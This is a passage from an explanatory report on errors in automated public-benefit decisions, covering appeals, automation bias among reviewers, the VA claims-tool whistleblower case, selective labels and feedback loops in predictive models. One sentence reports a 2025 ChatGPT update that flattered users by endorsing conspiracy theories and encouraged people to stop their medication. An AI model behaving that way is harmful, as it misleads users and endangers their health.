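The South African official added that most appellants now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results". If they give up, the number of appeals will fall without the checks getting any more accurate.

The government's lawyers told the appeal court that people could correct the faulty database and then appeal. Twala thought it absurd to expect poor applicants to keep the government's databases up to date. A correction might help someone whose name is still on an old unemployment record, but it would not help someone who had received a gift, because the bank's record of the deposit is correct.

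The lawyers' argument about scale is harder to answer. The system handles about 15 million people, and they warned of "administrative paralysis" if officials had to replace the automated process. A million appeals a month, at ten minutes each, would occupy more than 1,000 people full time. But if a scheme produces that many appeals, improving its checks is more important than expanding the tribunal. The Institute for Economic Justice would accept applicants' own declarations and audit a random sample, which would be quicker but would let through some people who don't qualify.

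Twala went further and found that the government had kept the bank checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The Treasury says the checks prevent fraud and waste. If Twala is right, the wrongful refusals resulted partly from the government's aim for the system, and a better appeal process would work against that aim.

### Why the rule can survive

A tribunal normally decides only the case in front of it. If the savings rule causes all 5,000 errors in the housing system, 360 tenants win their appeals and the ministry goes on underpaying the other 4,640. At 150 per tenant, it pays the winners 54,000 a month and keeps 696,000 that it owes the others. Paying the winners therefore costs the ministry less than correcting the rule would.

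Like Michigan's agency, the ministry can also avoid a ruling by dropping disputed cases. If it gives in early to tenants with good lawyers, the people best able to expose the fault have little reason to keep fighting.

Frequent reassessment makes this worse. South Africa's agency checks recipients every month, but the tribunal has 90 days to decide an appeal. By the time someone wins, the same outdated record may have caused three more refusals.

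### From one complaint to everyone affected

Complaints about a shared fault are more useful when combined. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent way to do this. People affected by an AI system report specific experiences, an administrator analyses the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and certain patterns lead to action. A US register of health problems after vaccination already works like this. One report of heart inflammation proves little, but officials investigate when an unusual number follow the same vaccine.

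Suppose 200 tenants report a wrong housing payment, and 150 of them had moved money out of savings, which only 10 per cent of all tenants do in a typical month. The difference suggests that the error is connected to these transfers. Investigators can't tell from the reports how many people the ministry has underpaid, because many victims will never report anything, but they can check every file with a transfer in it.

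Informal reports have sometimes been enough to get a faulty system corrected. In April 2025 users complained online that an update to ChatGPT had made it endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues note that this fault was widespread among different kinds of users and entertaining to post about. A wrong housing payment is unlikely to be either. They propose a public reporting system for AI, but they knew of none like it in mainstream use.

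The developer, the agency that uses the system or an outside body could collect the reports. For benefits, an ombudsman would be better than a ministry that gains from its own errors, as long as the ministry had to respond to the findings. The ombudsman would also have to check whether an organised campaign or many AI-written complaints had created a false pattern.

Group litigation can go further, because a court can strike down the rule itself. The Institute for Economic Justice supported its case with sworn statements from 79 grant applicants. Twala treated their uncontradicted evidence as a sign that the database checks were unreasonable, whereas a single refusal might have been bad luck. Joining together also spares each person the cost of a lawyer.

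But litigation can be very slow. The two organisations went to court in July 2023, and more than three years later they were still waiting for the appeal judgment. The Black Sash case led to a higher income limit within about two months because the government settled. Courts also hesitate to decide how public money is spent. Twala found the size of the grant unconstitutional, but he ordered ministers to produce a plan for raising it rather than setting a new amount himself.

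A government could correct far more errors by reopening every similar case once one appeal exposes a faulty rule. The tribunal would record why the appellant had won. The agency would then find everyone to whom it had applied the same rule, recalculate their payments and send them any money owed without waiting for a claim. If the savings rule caused all 5,000 errors, reopening cases after one successful appeal could correct them all. If it caused only half, reopening would correct 2,500, and ordinary appeals would correct 7.2 per cent of the rest, or 180. The total of 2,680 is more than twice what the ministry could achieve by perfecting any one step of the appeal process.

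Besides good records, this requires someone outside the agency to decide which cases are similar, because officials who want to save money can always find a difference between two files. British tax tribunals use a narrower method. A judge decides a lead case and applies the result to other appeals that raise the same issue. That saves time, but in the housing example it would cover at most the 600 tenants who had appealed.

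Recalculation may also reveal that the ministry has paid some tenants too much. If it demanded the money back, one tenant's successful appeal could put another in debt, and people might be afraid to report mistakes. The ministry could avoid this by paying underpaid tenants what it owes them for past months but correcting overpayments only from the next payment on.

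## Can officials notice and report an AI system's mistakes?

Ines sees one wrong payment, but a clerk who handles a hundred files a week may see the same odd result in several of them. Officials could therefore find a faulty rule before any tenant appeals, and stop some wrong decisions before they are sent out. Governments rely on this when they promise that a person will check the AI's output. The check works only if officials notice the mistake, have the time and power to act, and can report it to someone who will take it seriously.

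### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment that demonstrated it. Students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit. Those who had only the gauges responded correctly to 97 per cent of events. Others also had a computer to prompt them, and they caught only 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, although their gauges were reliable.

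Experience partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right category for 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right, but for only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

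Training people about AI may not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the doctors with sound advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and limited to medicine, but the doctors knew more about their subject and about AI than many benefits clerks would.

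An office would not keep an AI system that was wrong half the time, so its reviewers have to find rare errors. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. In 10,000 pictures, that comes to 350 missed tools in the first case and 30 in the second. If reviewing files is like searching pictures, a more accurate system still lets fewer mistakes through in total, but its reviewers catch a smaller share of the mistakes it makes. A short trial full of errors would then overstate the share that reviewers catch in normal use.

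In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors than those who welcomed it. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged, instead of only flagging it, apparently because disagreeing took extra work.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

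Officials don't defer to computers in every setting. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' jobs. Participants received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people deferred to the algorithm no more than to the human expert.

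This result is compatible with the cockpit experiment, which compared a computer's help with no help. People may follow bad advice about equally whether it comes from software or from a colleague. If so, an agency would gain little by replacing the algorithm with an expert whose predictions are just as bad.

The second Dutch experiment also tested what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, which means accepting advice when it matches a stereotype. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped group. Reviewers who do this would correct the system's mistakes about some people but let through the same mistakes about others, so human review could make a biased system more unfair.

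The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it had no comparison group of officials unaware of the scandal. If they are right, public attention to one failure can improve checking elsewhere, though perhaps only while people remember it.

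### Losing the skill to check

A clerk who learned the housing rules by calculating benefits can see that something is wrong with a payment of 150, but may lose this ability after several years of approving the computer's figures.

The best evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's own skills comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a growth that could become cancerous in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compares two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall. The possible loss of skill is still serious, because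 the doctors were experienced and the fall appeared within months.

New staff may never acquire the skill needed to notice an AI system's mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67 per cent. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. So the loss depends partly on how people use the tool, which managers can influence.

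An office can easily overlook skill loss because nobody needs the old skill while the system works. The loss becomes clear when the system fails, and by then the people who could have trained the others may have left.

### Reviewers without time or authority

An official who does notice an error may still let it pass. Suppose a reviewer has a 480-minute day and a quota of 60 files. Approving a file takes 4 minutes, and disputing the AI's result takes another 30:

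time left for disputes = 480 − 60 × 4 = 240 minutes, or 8 disputes

If the manager raises the quota to 80 files, the official has 160 minutes left, enough for 5 disputes instead of 8. Any suspicious files after the fifth go through unexamined. No rule has changed, and the manager can still truthfully say that a person reviews every decision.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability benefits to former soldiers, is under this kind of pressure. In August 2026, *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) described higher quotas for lawyers at the appeals board, compulsory overtime and more automation. One veteran, Paul Rushing, received a refusal that mentioned medical problems unrelated to his own, and concluded the text came from another veteran's letter. Whether a person or a program made the error, anyone who compared the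 letter with his file would have noticed it. The number of veterans waiting for a second review of their claims had doubled since January 2025.

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that governments should stop relying on reviewers in this position. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. His first objection is that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them. His second is that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty or controversial system seem acceptable, so an agency can adopt something that the public would otherwise reject. When the system fails, the agency and the supplier can blame the clerk who approved the result.

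Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, and show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the agency's case before it could go ahead. Agencies would have to run experiments before adopting an algorithm, instead of leaving academics to do so afterwards. But an agency could still run its experiment with well-rested reviewers and then impose a quota, so it would have to repeat the test in normal working conditions.

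Some officials do catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an example at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software gave each call a risk score to help staff decide whether to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where overriding the recommendation needed a supervisor's approval. They considered the score alongside their own information about the call, whereas a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has nothing to compare it with.

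In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out four general conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Exhaustion undermines an overseer's control over their conduct, and the Dutch officials who checked files by hand while assuming that the parents were lying lacked fitting intentions. The conditions describe oversight that could work, which partly answers Green's first objection. They also support his second, because a ministry that promises oversight without meeting them gives the public false comfort. Even a reviewer who meets all four usually cannot change a faulty rule and has to persuade someone who can.

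### The fellow who timed the veterans' claims

In October 2020 Babatunde Oguntade joined the VA as a Presidential Innovation Fellow, one of the technologists the US government brings in for short terms. His task was to shorten the wait for disability decisions. The department already had an AI tool for the first step of a claim. It read the veteran's own description of an injury, such as "ringing in the ear", and assigned an official category, so the claim could enter the computer system without a clerk.

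The tool looked like a success. The General Services Administration, which ran the fellowship, describes what appears to be the same tool under another name in its undated *Using AI to reduce Veteran wait time for benefits claims*. It says the tool handled more than 400,000 claims without human intervention and saved $1.5 million in labour. The department also expected decisions to come three to five days sooner, according to *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026).

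Oguntade measured the time from a claim's arrival to the final decision. GSA's *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap* (2021), a blog post that Oguntade (2021) wrote with the department's approval, compares claims from January 2020 to January 2021:

| | Started by AI | Started by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Time to enter the system | 3.6 days | 3.8 days |
| Conditions listed per claim | 9 | 11 |
| Offices that handled the claim | 3 | 2 |
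| Time to final decision | 88.2 days | 83 days |

The tool saved a few hours at the start, but the claims it handled took about five days longer overall. The promised saving was also implausible. Oguntade estimated that even entering every claim instantly would speed up decisions by less than three days, because most of the time went on gathering evidence and correcting entries later.

The comparison cannot prove that the tool caused the delay. The department did not assign claims to the tool at random, and claims that arrive by different routes may differ in ways the records don't show. But the AI's claims listed fewer conditions, so one would expect them to go faster. The labour saving could also be real, since a tool can save clerks time at intake while creating more work for the offices that receive the claims.

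No appeal could have exposed this delay, because a veteran who waits 88 days can't tell that the wait would otherwise have been 83, and has no wrong decision to contest. To detect it, someone had to compare many thousands of claims, and only people inside the department had the records.

Santiago recounts what happened next, drawing on the later court opinion. In March 2021, Oguntade told his supervisor that the tool was making wrong predictions and that the gains claimed for it were false. A larger analysis, of 716,000 claims, again showed a delay of five days on average, and of nine weeks for complicated claims. The department then deployed a new version without changing the part that classified the claims. In May, Oguntade went to the chief technology officer. By July the department had withdrawn the tool, because the model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times".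 The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending Oguntade's contract. The department removed him on 7 July, with a performance rating of "Fully Successful".

The warning reached someone with authority, and the practice changed within about four months, far sooner than in any of the benefit scandals. But what happened to Oguntade may deter the next analyst who finds a fault from reporting it.

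### What the court decided

Oguntade appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints against their agencies. The board dismissed the case without examining what had happened, ruling that his claims fell outside its jurisdiction. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that dismissal on 22 September 2026 in *Oguntade v. MSPB*.

The ruling concerns jurisdiction. US law protects federal staff who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement, but they must make a believable allegation of it to get a hearing. The judges held that Oguntade had done so. His disclosures were detailed and supported on their face, and it was plausible that using the unchanged tool on live claims again was a serious error that reasonable people would not dispute. The judges did not decide whether the tool was defective or whether the department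 removed him because he had criticised it. He still has to show that his disclosures contributed to his removal. Even if he does, the department can win by presenting clear and convincing evidence that it would have removed him anyway.

According to Santiago, a concurring opinion added that the ruling should not discourage the department from experimenting to reduce its backlog, though the department seemed to have been unresponsive to reasonable attempts to raise concerns. The worry about experiments is fair, because managers would avoid pilots if every disappointing one counted as gross mismanagement. But an agency learns from a pilot only if it listens to the person who measures the results.

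The decision came more than five years after the removal, and it only lets the case begin. A right that takes this long to enforce does little to reassure an employee who has evidence of a problem but depends on their salary.

### The department's newer tools

In December 2021, five months after Oguntade left, the department introduced another automated system, which gathered medical evidence and summarised it for staff, at first only for high blood pressure claims. The department's inspector general examined 60 of these claims for *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023), and 27 per cent had errors, according to MOAA's *VA’s Automated Benefits System Made Errors*. Sixty claims are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The lead auditor attributed the errors largely to software that failed to recognise data, and thought they were mostly fixable. He also wanted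 the department to study whether automation was faster and better than the traditional process, the same question Oguntade had asked about the earlier tool.

Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation at the department, told The War Horse that its current tool, Automated Decision Support, does not make the final decision on a veteran's disability rating. He said that about 86 per cent of a claim's waiting time had gone on collecting and making sense of evidence and then delivering the decision to the veteran, and that making the decision was among the quickest parts. The tool is therefore advisory, but an official who decides from a summary cannot notice a medical record that the summary leaves out without reading the whole file, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

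Staff have complained about this generation of tools too. Representative Nikki Budzinski told a hearing in July that some employees had reported incorrect information from the claims software (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). In November, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported employees' accounts of mistakes by an automated tool that can delay or deny benefits. Such accounts can't establish how often the software is wrong, but an auditor can use them to decide where to look.

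The department has publicly answered that the technology speeds up claims and that people will remain part of the process. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports Representative Tim Kennedy's objection that "speed does not equal success". The staff who complain are the people in the process, and their complaint is about the information they receive, so keeping them there does not settle the matter.

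For some claims, no official is in a position to notice a mistake. When a veteran dies of a service-related condition, the family can claim a survivor's benefit. According to Task & Purpose, an automated tool reads the death certificate and the application, applies coded rules and, if it grants the claim, produces the decision and the letter. The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that at least 2 per cent of decisions had legal errors, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. At least 8,000 decisions or letters left out findings in the family's favour and had other faults, such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. A family that appeals needs those findings to know which facts the department has already accepted.

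An error rate of 2 per cent might be better than human staff achieve, but only a comparison with manual claims would show whether it is. The more troubling finding is that the department checked the quality of automated claims less rigorously than that of manual ones. VA OIG warned that the faults would recur until the department changed the rules behind them, since the system applies the same rules every time. When no clerk handles a claim, the quality reviewer may be the only official who could notice a mistake.

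The department's quality staff agreed that the inspector general had identified real errors. The benefits administration accepted the recommendation about quality checks but rejected any suggestion that automated and manual claims need identical checklists. The inspector general replied that it was not asking for identical ones. The administration has a point, because reviewers should look for different errors in each kind of claim. A tired clerk may misread a date, while software may misread every date in a certain format.

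### Testing the reviewers

Airports already use the planted errors that Kasneci and Kasneci recommend: they insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage. Suppose the housing office puts 50 wrong calculations among 2,000 genuine ones, and reviewers catch 20 of them, or 40 per cent. They also catch 30 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as hard to see as planted ones, there were about

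30 ÷ 0.4 = 75

genuine errors, and 45 got through. The office learns how good its reviewers are and roughly how many tenants it has failed. Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. The office must remove the planted files before anyone receives a payment based on them, and it should not punish reviewers for low scores when its own quota leaves them no time. The test works poorly for faults that nobody has thought of, because nobody will plant them.

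Reviewers may also do better if they form a view before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and similar measures on 199 people for *To Trust or to Think*. The measures reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but they take time, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An office could require reviewers to form their own view first on a random tenth of its files, which would keep them in practice without taking much time.

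When officials reject the AI's result, the agency should record the rejection and the reason. Like tenants' complaints, these records can reveal a shared fault when someone combines them, even if each of forty clerks saw only one odd calculation. But the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that if disagreeing means filling in a form and agreeing takes one click, more wrong results will go through. The agency could ask for only a one-line reason, or also require reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing is not always easier. Managers should not use the records to rank clerks by how often they disagree.

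### Getting an answer

Officials need a way to report mistakes without going through the managers responsible for the system. In the United States, federal employees can report to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that can require the head of a department to investigate and that sends the result to the president and Congress. According to the Office's *Whistleblower Disclosure Leads to Improvements in VA Refund Process* (2026), one disclosure at the VA, in a case that did not involve AI, led to changes that benefited hundreds of thousands of veterans. The VA also removed Oguntade, so its culture alone can't explain the different outcome in this case, where an outside body had the power to demand an answer.

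Protection has to cover the people most likely to find faults in AI, and many of them are on short contracts. Seven former employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency sued in July 2026 after losing their jobs. They say the agency singled them out for signing a public declaration of dissent because they had fewer civil service protections than others (Wagner 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). No court has yet tested their account, but a temporary data scientist who reads about it may well decide not to report an AI system's faults.

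Whoever hears a retaliation case should also be independent of the employer. *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (Wagner, 2026) reports that new US rules move several types of employee appeal from the Merit Systems Protection Board to the Office of Personnel Management. That office manages personnel policy for the president, who also heads the agencies that employees are complaining about. Even after an employee wins, someone may need to check that the agency complies. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed retaliation cases at the Department of Veterans Affairs and wanted the department's whistleblower office to monitor whether the department carries out its settlements.

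Protecting critics from dismissal does not oblige anyone to consider their criticism. The US State Department's Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War, goes a little further. Diplomats can use it to send objections to senior officials, who are supposed to give a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. Often the policy does not change, and it need not when the objection is to aims that an elected government is entitled to choose.

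For an AI system, a duty to answer could be stricter, because many warnings concern facts that someone can check. If the VA had been under such a duty in March 2021, the chief technology officer would have had to state in writing, within perhaps 30 days, whether Oguntade's figures were wrong, and if so where. An inspector general would have received both the warning and the reply. The department could still have kept the tool, but it could hardly have returned the same classifier to service without explaining why. Answering takes staff time, and some warnings will be mistaken or self-serving, so the agency might have to reply in full only to warnings that come with data, such as a clerk's record of forty overrides, or that several employees make independently.

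## How can a system's own data hide its mistakes?

Babatunde Oguntade could expose the slow claims tool because the Department of Veterans Affairs had recorded how long every claim took. But some mistakes never enter an agency's records, and sometimes the system's own decisions distort the records that officials would use to check it. An agency can then retrain its model on those records every year and grow more confident in a wrong answer instead of correcting it.

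### Refusals that leave no trace

Suppose the housing office receives 10,000 applications, grants 8,000 and refuses 2,000. It checks the households it pays and finds 160 that earned too much, so it reports an error rate of 2 per cent. Nobody checks the refusals. If 400 of the refused households qualified, the office made 560 mistakes and knows about 160 of them. It will hear about some of the others through appeals, but most people never appeal. The office could lower its reported error rate by refusing more of the doubtful cases.

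In what researchers call the selective labels problem, a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example: a court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on these records learns only about people whom a judge thought safe enough to release. If judges have always detained harmless people from one district, the records contain no evidence of the mistake. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces back to work from 1983. If only patients with a suspicious first test go on to have the definitive one, doctors will overestimate how much disease the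 first test catches.

Governments sometimes tie money only to the errors they can see. From 2027, US states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP, the main food aid programme, depending on how often they pay the wrong amount. The national error rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025, according to USDA (2026). Wrong refusals don't count towards this rate, so, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) observes, a state that refused every applicant would have an error rate of zero.

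Reviewers do sample SNAP refusals and terminations separately, and found errors in 43.81 per cent of them in 2024. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that even a correct refusal counts as an error if the notice was unclear. FRAC therefore overstates the problem when it treats this rate as the share of people wrongly turned away. But a state that reduces the rate saves nothing under the new formula.

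### Patrols that follow the records

Police records are also misleading because patrols help to create them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two districts and one officer. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Every day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer patrols the district that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

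Suppose that districts A and B have equal crime, but that A starts with 60 records and B with 40. The officer goes to A 60 per cent of the time and is equally likely to find a crime in either place, so the next record comes from A with a probability of 60 per cent. A's expected share of the records after that is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60.6/101 = 0.6

The same is true at every later step. After 10,000 new records, we should expect about 6,060 in A and 4,040 in B, and an analyst might take the size of the dataset as proof that A is more dangerous. In any one city, A's share of the records drifts at first and then settles, usually between 50 and 70 per cent. That level depends on the starting records and early luck, not on crime. If the officer had tossed a coin each morning to choose between A and B, A's share would have fallen to about 50.1 per cent.

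Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. With the same starting records, the probability that the next record comes from A is

(60 × 0.10) ÷ (60 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.11) = 57.7 per cent

This is below A's current share of 60 per cent, so the share tends to fall. It ought to stop at 47.6 per cent, which is A's true share of the crime. But at that point only 45.2 per cent of new records come from A, so the share keeps falling, and in the long run every patrol goes to B.

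With rates this close and no record ever deleted, B would need more than a trillion records to reach a share of 90 per cent. The process is much quicker when the rates differ more and the system deletes old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days in two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and giving each record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after each round. The simulation ended up sending all patrols to the district with more crime, although its crime justified only 56.7 per cent of them. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore and found that they were spread more evenly on the first day than about a year later. A benefits office that sends investigators wherever they found fraud before would create the same kind of feedback loop.

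Ensign and colleagues also found a repair. The more often the system sends police to a district, the more of that district's discovered crimes it should leave out of its data. If patrols are split 60 to 40, it keeps 40 per cent of the crimes found in A and 60 per cent of those found in B:

A: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

B: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

Districts with equal crime now produce records at an equal rate, and A's share moves towards one half. If the crime rates are 10 and 11 per cent, new records arrive in the same 10 to 11 ratio. The system could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

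The repair assumes that a patrol finds crime at the true rate wherever it goes. If officers search more people per visit in A, the reweighted records will still exaggerate A's crime. Crimes reported by residents reduce the feedback but don't remove it, and people in some areas report less than in others. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists both problems among the risks of such systems. If no patrol ever visits B, the records contain no discovered crimes there to reweight.

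### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the records but do not change crime. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. A bank that considers a customer risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative (*Performative Prediction*, 2020).

Some predictions lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. A patient with a high score on QRISK3, which estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke, may receive statins and stay healthy as a result. A model retrained on such patients could underestimate the risk for people like them, who might then go without treatment. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that this effect is stronger when the model and the treatment are better.

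Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the cases that arise once an agency uses the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the size of the model's error on a case Z. The performative risk of the model is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

This is the model's average error in the world its own use creates. A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the cases in D(θ*). An agency that retrains such a model on the latest data gets the same model back.

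Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that is one half, a distance of 8 shrinks to at most 4, then 2, then 1. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle. For example, when a traffic app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road. The app then predicts a clear road, and the drivers return.

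A model can make accurate predictions and remain unchanged by retraining, yet still lead to bad decisions. Suppose an employment office offers training to everyone whose predicted chance of finding work is at least 50 per cent. Training raises the share of people who find work from 40 to 80 per cent, whatever their age. The model initially predicts an 80 per cent chance for younger people and 40 per cent for older people, so only the younger people are offered training. A year later, the results match the predictions, and retraining changes nothing. But if the model had predicted 80 per cent for everyone, everyone would have received training and that prediction would have come true as well.

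The second model is also better by the usual technical standard. If half of the jobseekers are older, and ℓ is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the performative risk is 0.20 for the first model and 0.16 for the second. The office would never discover this by retraining. The convergence theorem doesn't help either, because with a cut-off at 50 per cent, a tiny change in someone's score can decide whether they get the training.

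Perdomo and colleagues proved that under somewhat stricter conditions every stable model is close to the one with the lowest performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that the two can be far apart when those conditions don't hold. Even the lowest performative risk is a doubtful goal for a government. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, but the more confidently a side is predicted, the more likely it becomes. If this effect is moderate, the stable model predicts 75 per cent, and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 83 per cent, which raises the actual rate only to 77 per cent. Its risk is still lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. An employment office could likewise reduce its errors by making some people's poor job prospects even worse.

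### Checking decisions at random

The simplest way to find wrong refusals is to pick some decisions by lot and investigate them thoroughly. If about 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, and the office wants to know the rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825 decisions

The sample needed is almost the same size whether the office made 100,000 decisions or ten million. At two hours per decision, the audit would take two people about a year. To get within half a point, they would have to check four times as many decisions. The audit is also much less precise for small groups. If 5 per cent of the decisions concern foreign nationals, the sample will contain about 91 such decisions, and the margin of error for that group will be about 4.5 points. An office that wants reliable figures for foreign nationals, or for refusals,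 has to draw a separate sample.

US unemployment insurance has an audit system that doesn't rely on case files alone. The Department of Labor requires states to draw random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators check them by conducting new interviews and collecting new evidence. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke 2025), a National Employment Law Project report, shows that between 9 and 19 per cent of denials over the past ten years were improper. In 2023, 11 per cent of denials based on a worker's past wages were improper nationally, compared with 35 per cent in Georgia. The Georgia sample had 146 cases, so chance alone cannot explain so large a gap. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98 per cent of the errors that investigators found in these Georgia denials, which points to a cause the state can correct for everyone.

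These audits have gaps too. Investigators look only at the reason the state originally gave for a denial. Because of the pandemic, the programme reported no figures for 2021, when a great many people depended on unemployment insurance. According to *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), the calculations work only if every case has the same chance of selection, auditors don't choose which months to count after seeing the errors, and the error rate hasn't changed by more than an assumed amount, a condition the audit itself can't confirm. Independent checks of any kind remain rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits five years of decisions at a public employment agency, found few other independent evaluations of public systems in use.

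### Deciding some cases without the system

An auditor can check whether Ines qualified for her benefit by looking up her income, but cannot check whether a detained defendant would have come to court, or whether an older jobseeker would have found work with training. To learn that, an agency has to treat some similar people differently, by releasing them or giving them training.

An agency can decide a random group of cases without the model and use them as a comparison. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) explains that the agency has to create this group deliberately, because people who received a score and then no treatment may have been affected by the score in other ways. A group that is too small gives a poor estimate, while everyone in a large one goes without whatever help the model provides. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, test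 for performative effects by varying the predictions at random and comparing the outcomes, and show that too few trials make a real effect impossible to detect. The employment office would notice a jump from 40 to 80 per cent with a few dozen people in each group. It would need nearly 10,000 in each for a good chance of detecting a rise from 49 to 51 per cent.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the idea that differences between officials can sometimes replace an experiment. Suppose a rota assigns defendants to judges, and one judge releases 90 per cent of them while another releases 60 per cent. The lenient judge's records then provide some evidence about the people whom the strict judge would have detained, but none about the 10 per cent whom both would detain.

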